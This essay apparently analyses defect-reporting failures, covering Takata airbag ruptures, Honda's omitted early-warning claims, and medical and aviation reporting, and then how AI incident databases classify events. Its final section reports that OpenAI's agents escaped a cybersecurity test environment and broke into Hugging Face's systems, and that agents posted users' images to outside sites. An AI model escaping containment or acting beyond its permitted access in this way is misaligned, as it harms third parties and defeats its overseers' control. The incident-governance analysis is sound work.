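Between August 2013 and April 2014, NHTSA received three owner complaints about airbag ruptures in cars outside the existing recalls. The cars were a 2005 Honda Civic, a 2003 Toyota Corolla and a 2005 Mazda 6. Borris describes all three as passenger-side failures, but the NHTSA document that opened the investigation, cited by the Senate Commerce Committee, lists the Honda and the Mazda as driver-side.

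NHTSA made informal enquiries, and in May 2014 Takata confirmed the three cases and disclosed three more, in a Nissan, a Dodge and another Toyota. All six cars had always been in Florida or Puerto Rico. NHTSA opened a formal investigation on 11 June, ten months after the first complaint. Borris credits the owners' complaints, and his chronology mentions no early warning reports.

At first, carmakers replaced inflators only in the most humid areas. In August 2014 an inflator ruptured in a Ford Mustang in North Carolina, outside those areas, and in November NHTSA called for a national recall of driver-side inflators. Takata refused, saying the data did not support one, but several carmakers went ahead anyway. On 18 May 2015 Takata filed four defect reports covering about 34 million inflators nationwide. A year later NHTSA extended the recalls to every Takata inflator that used ammonium nitrate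 without a drying agent (NHTSA, *Takata Recall Expansion*).

By 20 October 2015 the agency knew of 89 driver-side and 32 passenger-side ruptures, 98 alleged injuries and eight deaths, one of them abroad. Nearly one in ten driver-side ruptures had killed someone. The latest figures are at least 28 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026).

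Recognising a death could take years. Claims Journal (2024) reported that NHTSA confirmed the 28th death in September 2024, using new information from Honda, although the crash had happened in Alabama in 2018. Repairs were also slow. By the end of 2014 dealers had reportedly fixed only about 2 million of the 17 million cars recalled, so many people were still driving with dangerous inflators after the regulator had found the defect.

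### What Takata knew and withheld

In late May 2000, before Takata had sold any of the inflators, three driver's inflators ruptured during tests meant to show that the production line worked. The final report to the carmaker, dated 23 June, left out the ruptures and contained other false data. Two Takata engineers documented the discrepancies that autumn, but there is no sign that anyone acted or told the carmaker.

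TK Holdings calls this misreporting "totally unacceptable" but maintains that it did not cause the later ruptures. It blames the test failures on finely milled fuel, which it stopped using in October 2000. A statistician it consulted found no difference in rupture rates between inflators made with and without that fuel. The argument serves the company's interests but is fairly convincing, because the defect takes years to develop and the carmakers' tests did not reproduce long exposure to humidity. Honda would have learned from honest results that the design had little safety margin, though probably not that the inflators would deteriorate with age.

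Takata continued to falsify test results. In January 2005 an engineer, Bob Schubert, listed eight changes to the test reports for another inflator and called them "a clear misrepresentation of the facts", according to a 2016 follow-up by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. Carmakers began recalling that type of inflator in 2015. Around 2010, after two drivers had died, staff in Japan altered burst-test results for an experimental inflator and reported good results to Honda. Takata told the committee that the design never went into production.

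In March 2013, a Takata director objected to the limits on one recall. He wrote in his notes that their stated basis was a "blatant misrepresentation" of the production records, and that the limits might leave out dangerous inflators. He refused to present the limits to a carmaker, and a senior colleague said that someone else would. In June 2014, Takata told carmakers that some of its records were incomplete, and the carmakers had to widen their 2013 recalls.

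Takata also did not tell NHTSA about the first known rupture, in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003, either when it learned of the rupture or during the recall query. One of its American engineers asked in 2010 whether the company should report it, according to Fortune's *Takata Failed to Report 2003 Air Bag Rupture to NHTSA* (2016). Takata described the case in a defect report in May 2015. It said that its answer to the agency during the query had concerned a different production period. Takata blamed the rupture on too much propellant, which may well be right, since the inflator was only 17 months old and most of the early Honda ruptures came after six to nine years. But hearing of the case in 2010 would have alerted NHTSA that the problem might not be confined to Honda.

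The company also halted its global safety audits between 2009 and 2011 for financial reasons. When an auditor visited its Mexican plant in May 2011, he found unsealed bags of ammonium nitrate and contaminated propellant stored near good material, and noted that headquarters in Tokyo would not see his report. In a more serious allegation that remains disputed, two former employees told the New York Times that Takata had secretly tested 50 scrapyard inflators in 2004, that two had cracked, and that executives had ordered staff to delete the data. Takata denied testing any such inflators that year.

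### Why counting reports was a weak tool

The defect produced very few incidents. A degrading inflator does not stall the car or light a warning lamp, so owners had nothing to complain about and dealers had nothing to repair. The defect could show itself only when a crash set off the air bag, and even then most inflators worked. The 121 ruptures known in October 2015 amount to fewer than four for every million inflators in Takata's May 2015 filings.

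The delay made matters worse because early warning reports had a ten-year limit. The 2001 Hondas passed it in 2011, just as inflators of their age were becoming more dangerous. When the passenger inflator of a 2001 Civic ruptured in Puerto Rico late that year, Honda told NHTSA, though the reporting rule no longer required it to.

The cases were also scattered across brands. The six that prompted the 2014 investigation involved five makes. Each carmaker reports only on its own vehicles, and the reports don't identify the inflator's manufacturer. Takata could see cases from all its customers, but federal rules require parts makers to report only deaths. An analyst comparing models would have seen only isolated air bag injuries.

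The cases had climate in common, which a quarterly count by model and component cannot show. The pattern was visible by April 2013. Borris counts six passenger-side ruptures in the United States by then, four of them in Puerto Rico and one in Florida. The sixth was in Maryland, but the car had spent most of its life in Florida. An incident record would have listed only Maryland, so an analyst would also have needed the car's history.

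### Would complete reports have changed the outcome?

Honda admitted in November 2014 that its reports had left out 1,729 claims of death or injury, some involving Takata air bags. The timing does not support blaming the delay on these omissions. By early 2010 NHTSA had already learned of most of the known ruptures, including the Alabama case, from Honda's and Takata's answers to its inquiry. It knew that two people had died and that Takata had already changed its explanation once. The missing records would have given the agency only a few more examples of a problem it believed Honda had fixed.

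Complete reports might have mattered more after the inquiry closed. Takata later listed 16 alleged ruptures in 2011 and 2012 and 18 in 2013, although it may have learned of some only years afterwards. If every carmaker had promptly reported each rupture individually, with its location and the supplier of the part, NHTSA could have found the link to hot climates perhaps a year or two before June 2014. But NHTSA would have had to collect information it did not ask for, on cars older than its rules covered.

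Testing old inflators would probably have done more, and by 2009 Takata was already collecting them. Testing can miss defects, though. Takata analysed more than 1,000 inflators from outside the recall that year, and every one it set off worked properly. Carmakers have since used the method successfully. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with Takata inflators that do contain a drying agent. None had ruptured, but long-term monitoring and computer models of how the propellant ages had shown early signs of degradation. Honda limited its recall to 14 hot or humid states and territories.

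## Why reports go missing

Honda left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its early warning reports. The omissions probably did little to delay the Takata recalls, but they are the best evidence of how a maker's reports fail to reach NHTSA, because Honda had all the claims in its own files. In September 2014, Honda asked a lawyer to find out what had happened. Klein (2014) interviewed about 20 current and former employees and found, in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*, that most of the problems began with the way Honda set up its reporting in 2003.

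### How a claim dropped out

Honda's law department handled claims involving death or injury. Some arrived as lawsuits or letters, but many began as telephone calls to customer relations, which sent the lawyers a summary. Staff then opened a file in the department's database. Each quarter a program copied the reportable files to the office that submits Honda's reports to NHTSA.

The law requires carmakers to report written claims and notices, but not telephone calls. Honda's database had one field for the date of a written claim and another for the date of a "verbal" one. If the written date was blank, Honda's program assumed that the customer had only telephoned and left the file out of its reports.

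The staff who filled in these fields did not know that a claim without a written date would go unreported. Typically a customer telephoned, an assistant opened a file without a written date, the customer later sent a letter, and nobody went back to add the date. In its 2007 manual, Honda told staff to add the date if a written claim came later, but not that the claim would otherwise go unreported. Honda revised the manual in 2011 and again left this out, apparently because the people who wrote it did not know either.

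One claim lost this way concerned the driver killed by a Takata inflator in Oklahoma in May 2009. Honda received the written claim that July, according to Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014), but the field was blank. NHTSA got the details in September from a separate list of ruptures that Honda sent.

The second fault involved the codes for customers' allegations. Honda's lawyers had hundreds of them, and the program had to convert each one into a broad federal category. A detailed code such as "lack of anti-lock brakes" had a federal equivalent, but the general heading "brakes" did not, so the program dropped the file when staff chose only the heading.

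The third cause was Honda's reading of the rule. Honda counted a notice of a possible defect only if someone had sent it unprompted. If a customer telephoned about a crash and Honda's investigator then obtained a police report saying that the air bags had not inflated, Honda did not count the report as a notice, because the company had asked for it. Honda could therefore collect written evidence of a possible defect and still conclude that it had nothing to report.

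### Definition mattered more than data entry

Klein's team reviewed the files on 2,306 matters that the program had left out. They found that Honda should have reported 431 of them under its own reading of the rule. They then reread the rest and counted any with a third-party document suggesting that the vehicle had caused an injury, however Honda had obtained the document. This added 1,298 matters.

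Honda's interpretation of one phrase thus accounts for three-quarters of the missing claims. Better training or software would not have prevented these omissions, because clerks who left the written date blank in those files were following company policy.

Honda filed 1,144 death and injury claims in the same eleven years, according to a question-and-answer sheet by Honda (2014). A report in the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million* (2015) gave 1,114, which is probably a misprint and would change the result by less than a percentage point. The reporting rate, meaning the share of reportable events that Honda in fact reported, depends heavily on the definition:

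| Reading of the rule | Claims filed | Claims missed | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda's own | 1,144 | 431 | 73% |
| The broader one | 1,144 | 1,729 | 40% |

The second rate is the better estimate because Honda later admitted that its reading was wrong, but the rate is still approximate. It may be too low because the reviewers counted every doubtful file as reportable. It would be too high if the coding fault also left out lawsuits, because the audit covered only claims that had not become lawsuits.

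Klein concluded that Honda had not hidden the claims on purpose. Staff had also left the date blank in files on pressure washers and outboard motors, which carmakers do not have to report. The missing claims covered many kinds of fault and were spread across models roughly in line with sales. Klein's firm, Bowman and Brooke, already worked for Honda, so the conclusion was not independent, but the argument is convincing for the blank dates and missing codes. It is weaker for the narrow reading of the law, which somebody at Honda must have chosen. Honda called that reading a misunderstanding.

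The missing claims were not entirely random. Klein analysed 396 of them in detail, and 166 were about an air bag that had allegedly failed to inflate. Many of these air bags may have worked as designed, but the same complaint about GM's Cobalt had pointed to a fatal defect.

Honda had also left several kinds of repair out of its warranty counts, including goodwill repairs, extended warranties and "customer satisfaction" campaigns. Those campaigns would particularly interest a regulator looking for hidden defects, because in them a maker offers to fix a known problem without declaring a safety defect. Honda also counted property damage claims as warranty claims if it had paid them, and reported only the refused ones as property damage claims.

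### Two warnings, no follow-up

A Honda employee noticed in 2011 that the date fields might be affecting the reports, but nobody acted. In December Honda sent NHTSA a detailed list of Takata ruptures. Two employees of the Office of Defects Investigation compared the list with the early warning database and could not find about half a dozen of the ruptures. They called Honda in January 2012 to ask why.

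Jay Joseph, who ran Honda's reporting office, could explain two of them, because the cars were more than ten years old. He promised to look into the others. Honda's staff decided that the program was leaving out claims first recorded as verbal, and in March they began entering every new claim as written. That largely fixed the blank dates in new claims. Among the older ones, Honda searched only for files with neither a verbal nor a written date, and found just over 100. It missed all the files with only a verbal date, and it did not discover the coding fault.

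Nobody at Honda gave NHTSA an answer. Klein could not establish why, but suggested that each person who knew about the problem thought somebody else was dealing with it.

In May 2014, NHTSA officials told the DOT Office of Inspector General that one carmaker sent less early warning data than comparable companies and was "conservative" in its reporting. NHTSA did not press the company for an explanation. The auditors did not name the company, but the Center for Auto Safety identified it as Honda.

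The figures support the officials' suspicion. Honda reported 1,144 claims over 44 quarters, an average of 26 a quarter, while all makers of light vehicles together reported about 1,200 in the third quarter of 2008. Honda's average was about 2 per cent of that total, although it sold roughly a tenth of new cars in the United States at the time. The gap was big enough to justify a second telephone call, but Honda's customers may also have claimed less often than other people, because adding the missing claims would raise its share to only 5 per cent.

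Honda told NHTSA about the omissions on 17 October 2014, two years and nine months after the agency had first asked.

### A regulator that did not check

NHTSA has the legal power to inspect a maker's records to see whether the maker's early warning reports are complete. Agency officials told the auditors that NHTSA had never used this power. Staff checked that reports arrived on time, but not that they were complete, and the director of the Office of Defects Investigation said the office relied on the "honor system".

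Even a total failure to report could go unpunished for years. NHTSA discovered in November 2004 that a large maker of recreational vehicles was not sending death and injury data, and did nothing about it until September 2014. The auditors did not name this company either, but the details match Forest River, which NHTSA began investigating that month, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015). Forest River said it had not known it was failing to report until the agency's order arrived, according to a letter NHTSA sent the company. It accepted a $35 million penalty in 2015 but had to pay only $5 million in cash, with the rest deferred, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *NHTSA Fines Forest River $35 Million for Failure on Recalls and EWR*.

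Changes in a company's business caused other gaps. Ferrari was too small to have to file quarterly reports until its owner, Fiat, acquired Chrysler in 2011, which made Ferrari part of a large manufacturer. Ferrari still filed nothing for three years. It also failed to report three fatal incidents, which even small makers must report, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *NHTSA Fines Ferrari $3.5 Million for Failing to Submit Early Warning Reports* (2014).

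Fiat Chrysler had not added its new brands to its reporting software, which did not always recognise when reportable information had arrived or changed. The company admitted in NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015) that its failures went back to 2003, and it paid $70 million.

AutoInformed's *US DOT Fines Fiat Chrysler $70 Million more* lists six makers that NHTSA penalised for such failures in about fourteen months. This suggests that poor reporting was common and that the agency had not been looking for it. An outside firm, Safety Research & Strategies, had already found in February 2013 that two makers had not filed some death and injury claims, and it went to court to learn what NHTSA had done about it. According to *Inspector Agrees with SRS* (2015), in the firm's own publication The Safety Record, NHTSA had done "pretty much nothing". Nobody has audited a random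 sample of makers, so the industry's overall reporting rate is unknown.

### What penalties and audits achieved

Honda paid $35 million for the missing death and injury claims and another $35 million for the warranty claims. Each was the maximum Congress allowed for a related series of violations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015). The limit made the penalty a weak deterrent against long delays in reporting. A violation could cost $7,000 a day. If each of the 1,729 claims counted separately, the total would have grown by $12 million a day and reached the limit on the third day. After that, neither further delay nor more missing claims would have increased the fine. The department asked Congress for a limit of $300 million, and at the end of 2015 Congress raised it to $105 million.

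Besides requiring payment, NHTSA's *Consent Order* obliged Honda to file the missing reports, write down its procedures, train staff every year and publish two outside audits. The second audit, Deloitte's *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Reporting Process Assessment* (2016), found that the new procedures were working, apart from a few internal codes that still did not match the federal categories. But Deloitte relied on information from Honda and did not test whether the incident data were accurate. Its findings are good evidence that Honda now had a sensible process, but weaker evidence that the reports were complete.

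Honda's changes to its system are more reassuring because they leave less to individual judgement. Honda decided to report every death or injury file that its lawyers open, whether the claim is written or oral, as long as it meets the other conditions, so the company's definition of a notice no longer matters. Every internal code now has a federal equivalent. Each quarter Honda also compares all new claims with those it has marked for reporting, which should expose another fault of the same kind within months.

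NHTSA also caught Honda and Fiat Chrysler by comparing two lists. The agency told Fiat Chrysler about apparent discrepancies in late July 2015, and by September the company had found and admitted significant underreporting. Honda had left a similar question unanswered for nearly three years. Fiat Chrysler probably responded faster because it was under more pressure. It had just signed a consent order over its handling of recalls, and NHTSA had recently made an example of Honda. In December 2015, Congress funded extra staff to audit makers' reports.

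### Medicine and aviation

A reporting rate of 40 per cent would be high in medicine. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that, in the median study, 94 per cent of harmful drug reactions went unreported. Congressional auditors estimated in 1986 that the US Food and Drug Administration heard of fewer than 1 per cent of the problems that hospitals had with medical devices.

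The drug studies compared the number of reports with all the harm researchers could find, while Klein looked only at claims already in Honda's files. Many people hurt in a crash never write to the carmaker, so the share of all possible defect injuries that reached NHTSA must have been well below 40 per cent.

The reasons for not reporting look similar, however. In 2012 the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospital staff had reported 14 per cent of cases of harm to patients in their hospitals' own reporting systems. In 61 per cent of cases they had not thought the event was reportable, and in the other 25 per cent they would normally have reported it but did not. As at Honda, mistaken ideas about what counted led to more missing reports than lapses did.

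Aviation has tried to get more reports by protecting the people who make them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports.

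The FAA also offers limited immunity to pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it to NASA within ten days. The FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. This immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so confidentiality and immunity seem to persuade people to describe near misses. Nobody can tell from that number what share of near misses they report, or say with confidence how many accidents the system has prevented. The immunity protects individuals, not airlines, so a similar rule could have helped a Takata engineer worried about his own part in false test reports, but it offers little to a company deciding whether to disclose a defect.

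### Why AI incidents go unreported

Researchers know much less about AI incidents, and nobody seems to have measured what share of them get reported. The public databases depend mainly on news coverage and on people who send in cases, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that searches reputable news media. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors.

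These sources will tend to include incidents that happen in public or make a good story. They are unlikely to include an AI agent's misbehavior inside its developer's network unless the developer disclosed it. The number of incidents they record may also rise because of more press interest rather than more danger. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording AI near misses.

AI developers have one advantage over carmakers, since software can record what a model does and search the records automatically. But automatic monitoring misses things too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. These were service faults, so the share may be different for dangerous behaviour.

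The model's developer, the cloud provider and the company that built a product on the model may also each have only part of the evidence, much as each carmaker saw only its own Takata ruptures. Keeping fuller records would help investigators but would mean storing more of what users type.

Companies also have reasons not to report, since a report can start an investigation, help someone suing the company, or put off customers. Firestone and GM were both wary of warning their customers openly. AI companies will probably be similarly cautious, but nobody has measured how many incidents go unreported because of it.

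NHTSA did not receive 45 per cent of Honda's reportable claims because of a disagreement over police reports, which suggests that many reports can go missing even when a company has no motive to hide them. Disagreement over what counts as an AI incident is still much wider, with some definitions including near misses and others covering only harm that has already happened.

### Protecting staff who speak up

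Employees often know what a company has left out of its reports. At Takata, engineers objected in writing to false test data years before the regulator learned of it. Since December 2015, US law has allowed the government to reward car industry employees who report safety violations with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, if these exceed $1 million. NHTSA made its first award in November 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had told it in 2016 about Hyundai's handling of engine defects. His information contributed to penalties against Hyundai and its affiliate Kia. The case shows that one insider can provide information missing from years of quarterly reports, but a single award in six years is too little evidence to show whether the reward leads many people to come forward.

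California's 2025 law on advanced AI models forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, the dangerous events that developers must report under the law. An engineer on another team who noticed something dangerous would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. The 2025 law also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people protected and weakened the safeguards.

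Protecting employees from retaliation would probably not have helped at Honda. The employee who spotted the fault in 2011 was apparently not punished, and several colleagues knew of it by early 2012. But it was nobody's job to deal with it. The reporting office drew on about eight sources of data, and nobody was responsible for understanding all of them. Klein's main recommendation was to put one person in charge.

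## How reports are classified, and how a pattern gets hidden

Honda's software dropped claims whose internal codes had no federal equivalent. Reports that do reach regulators can also stay hidden if they are coded under a category that nobody looking for the defect will check. Regulators accept this risk because they need categories. Nobody can read the roughly 10 million warranty claims that carmakers count in a quarter, but an analyst can see that steering claims on one model have doubled.

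Grouping reports only works if everyone files the same fault in the same category. Suppose a model normally produces about 100 reports a quarter in each category, and a new defect adds 30. Thirty extra reports in one category would probably stand out, but ten extra in each of three would look like ordinary variation.

### Twenty-four codes for 15,000 parts

NHTSA's early warning rules have 24 codes for vehicles. Twenty-two name a system or part, such as steering, seats or electrical, and two name events, fire and rollover. The DOT Office of Inspector General says an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components, which works out to nearly 700 per part code. NHTSA staff gave the auditors the example of a faulty air bag component inside a seat. A maker could defensibly file it under air bags, seats or the electrical system.

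When makers asked which code to use, NHTSA's analysts declined to advise them and let each company decide. Staff told the auditors that giving more guidance would require a new rule. This made comparisons between makers unreliable. If one company always files such faults under seats, an analyst can still notice a rise in its seat reports, but a rival using the same part may file them under air bags. Even tracking one company's reports over time depends on that company being consistent, and GM had filed the same ignition fault under several codes.

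Some miscoding looks deliberate. NHTSA staff said that some makers avoided the word "fire" in field reports and used phrases such as "strange odor" to avoid classifying the incident as a fire. Makers must report a fire whichever part caused it, but they may not have to report a smell that nobody links to a listed part. The auditors had no evidence of the motive beyond the staff's account, and a driver can smell burning without seeing flames, so the wording may sometimes be accurate. Either way, a later search of the reports for "fire" would miss incidents described like this.

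Owners make more mistakes than manufacturers, though they have less reason to. NHTSA's online complaint form made them choose up to three affected parts from a list of 18, which differed from the list manufacturers used. The employee who first screened the complaints, about 330 each working day in 2014, estimated that 50 to 75 per cent named the wrong parts. This is one person's estimate, not a measured sample, but that person saw every complaint. The form did not define its terms, even obscure ones such as "adaptive equipment". Definitions would have helped only up to a point, because a driver whose engine has just died cannot be expected to know whether the fuel pump or the ignition switch is at fault.

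From 2013, NHTSA required its more senior screeners to record what had led to each incident they reviewed, partly to correct errors in the complaints. An internal audit found that about half of these notes were wrong or lacked critical information. The screeners had the owner's full description, so a second reader is evidently not enough to make the data reliable.

### Symptom and cause

People who file reports record what they saw, but the defect may lie in another system. A clerk who reads that a Cobalt crashed and its air bags did not inflate will sensibly choose "air bags". Even if everyone at GM and NHTSA had coded perfectly, the stalls would have formed one group and the air bag failures another, and the switch that caused both would still have been hidden. Splitting the 24 codes into hundreds would not have joined the two groups either.

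Coding reports by cause instead can also hide a pattern, because nobody knows the cause when the first reports come in. Takata changed its explanation for the ruptured inflators several times in five years. If carmakers had filed each rupture under its supposed cause, they would have split reports of a rare event across several wrong categories.

After the GM recall, NHTSA told the auditors that it now looked for links between a symptom in one vehicle system and a failure in another. This is sensible, but an analyst needs documents to find such links, and counts by category are of little help.

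### Searching the text instead

An agency could instead search what people wrote. NHTSA received reports of GM's ignition fault under several codes, but many of them described a knee hitting the keys. A search for "knee" and "keys" would have grouped these reports. It would have missed most of the air bag crashes, because the people in those cars had no reason to mention the key. The searcher would also have needed to suspect the key already.

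To choose which field reports to read, NHTSA staff used a filter based on CRM-114, a program best known for catching spam e-mail. Filters of this type learn from examples that people have already sorted, then score new documents by how closely they resemble those examples. They are therefore better suited to finding repeats of a known problem than to finding a new one.

The auditors found several weaknesses in how NHTSA used it:

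- **Coverage.** The filter worked only on copies of non-dealer field reports, and it was the software that could not read GM's .docx files.
- **Testing.** NHTSA had not checked the filter against fresh data since 2009.
- **Repeatability.** The developer of one of NHTSA's statistical tests said that it should give the same result each time for the same data in the same order. Staff said that results differed between runs, and managers did not see this as a problem. The auditors did not name the test, but Yerazunis is the only developer on their list of experts, so it was probably this filter.
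- **The reports themselves.** One maker's field reports held a few lines summarising the complaint, while another's included the technician's analysis and the root cause. No filter can find a cause that nobody wrote down.

### How AI incidents are sorted

The main collections of AI incidents combine categories with free text and rely heavily on language models to assign the categories. Three are most relevant here.

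The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, had more than 1,500 entries by July 2026. Its editors group news stories and other public reports into incidents, including near misses, and the database hosts several classification schemes. The scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by harm. It separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically.

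GMF coders mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", so they can record a suspicion early and upgrade it later, which would have suited the car reports. But people have to apply these schemes, and coverage is limited. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels, in a database of more than 750.

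The OECD's monitor, with more than 16,600 entries, is almost fully automatic. Language models read news coverage and classify each event as an "incident" if harm occurred or a "hazard" if harm plausibly could have occurred. They also label the type of harm, the industry and the principle of responsible AI at stake. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event takes whichever status most of its articles receive. If two of three articles read like warnings about future harm, the event becomes a hazard, so journalists' framing can decide whether it counts as an incident.

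The third collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, and type of risk (7 broad domains and 24 narrower ones). The cause category covers whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release, but it does not identify a technical fault.

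Keeping separate labels for harm and cause is better than using a single list of parts. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several schemes can usefully coexist because they help answer different questions. They also point out a problem that any regulator would face. A list of methods written before the current generation of AI would now put most incidents under "other", but revising the list breaks comparisons with earlier years.

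### Do coders agree?

Researchers have measured how often people classifying the same material choose the same labels, though mostly on very small samples. Two measures are common. Overlap (the Jaccard index) is the number of labels that both coders chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one coder picks "cyberattack" and "loss of control", and the other picks "cyberattack" and "testing failure", the overlap is one in three. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

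κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted versions give more weight to larger differences, so harm ratings of 1 and 4 count as a greater disagreement than ratings of 2 and 3.

In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents using the tracker's five schemes. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was only 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for EU risk level. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), three coders applied a detailed reporting form to five AI security incidents, with an average overlap of 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, and they struggled to say whether an incident could happen to other AI systems, which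 a regulator would want to know.

Two other studies used similar methods. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* covers how organisations responded to incidents, and *Unmitigated?* covers the risks that large companies acknowledge in their documents, sorted by MIT's 24 narrower categories.

| Study | What people classified | Agreement between people | Agreement between a language model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
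| MIT | 10 incidents, severity of harm | Kappa 0.31 | Several models at or above the human level |
| MIT | 10 incidents, EU risk level | Kappa 0.56 | Four of eight models worse than chance at first |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 AI security incidents | Overlap 0.71 | Overlap about 0.55 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) | 300 records of responses, 32 categories | Overlap 0.66 | Overlap 0.76 and 0.81 |
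| *Unmitigated?* (2026) | Passages in company documents | Overlap 0.48 to 0.64 | Overlap 0.51 to 0.76 |

The recent studies suggest that language models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. MIT's comparison somewhat overstates the models' performance, because it used labels that the two reviewers had settled on after discussion, which are probably a steadier target than either reviewer alone. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five schemes only after the researchers rewrote the instructions using the same ten incidents. MIT plans to check the result on incidents it held back.

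More training would reduce the variation between coders but not remove it. Paeth and colleagues found that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures had this effect. A useful response is to mark the reports whose classification is in doubt. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), researchers had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security weakness or mark them as out of scope, then flagged the cases on which the models could not agree.

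High agreement would not settle the matter anyway. Any number of coders could have agreed that the Cobalt crashes belonged under "air bags".

### Matching reports by their text

Software is already very good at recognising when two reports describe the same event. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then ranked the known incidents by their similarity to a new report. On 475 test reports, the best model put the right incident among its top three 98.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 77.2 per cent when only the report's title was used. An older method based on matching words reached 58.4 per cent with the full text.

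This was an easier task than a regulator's. Every test report belonged to an incident already on file, so the program never had to decide whether a report described a new one. It also linked accounts of the same event, whereas finding a defect means linking different events with the same cause. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that matching reports by similar wording can miss causes that the reports do not describe. A program like theirs would readily match two newspaper stories about one Cobalt crash, but it would be unlikely to connect them with a driver's report of an engine cutting out on a freeway.

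### One break-in under several headings

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The OECD's monitor made at least four entries for this one event:

- OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, has the labels digital security and privacy.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, has digital security and accountability.
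- OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated 26 July, has digital security and safety, and puts the break-in on 22 July instead of 11 to 13 July.
- OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), dated 28 July, has digital security and safety, and adds another victim.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. That may explain why the first two entries, which came further apart, are separate. The last three came within days of each other, so the step that compares summaries to find duplicates seems to have failed as well. Anyone counting entries would conclude that AI agents had broken into companies four times.

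An event's labels also depend on when the OECD monitor adds the event, because it generates them at that point. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its models were responsible. The first OECD entry falls between those dates. It does not mention OpenAI or a test, and it still describes a data breach by an unidentified agent.

Other schemes would classify the event differently. In the table below, only the OECD's labels were actually assigned to the event. The labels in the other rows come from applying each scheme's published definitions to the facts.

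| Scheme | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | AI incident under "robustness & digital security", with economic and reputational harm | News reports described a hack that had already done harm |
| CSET | Cyberattack with tangible harm, or perhaps no tangible harm | Depends on whether the coder sees a break-in as observable damage |
| MIT risk domains | Malicious actors (cyberattack), or AI system safety and failures (loss of control) | The tracker allows only one domain |
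| GMF | Testing failure | A weakness in the test environment let the models out |
| Bieringer and colleagues' form | Out of scope | It does not yet cover AI agents |

MIT's labels for cause are no easier to apply. The agents meant to break in, but OpenAI did not mean them to. The break-in happened during a test, which suggests "before release", but some of the models involved were already public. MIT allows "other" as an answer, but *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that groups news reports into incidents, assigns each incident exactly one of eight combinations of answers to the same three questions, so its coders would have to pick one answer to each.

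The AI Incident Database handled the event best. Its record, *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026), combines 12 reports, and its editors updated the account as new facts emerged. But the database can also count many events as a single incident, as it did in a case linked from the same page, in which OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites 53 times.

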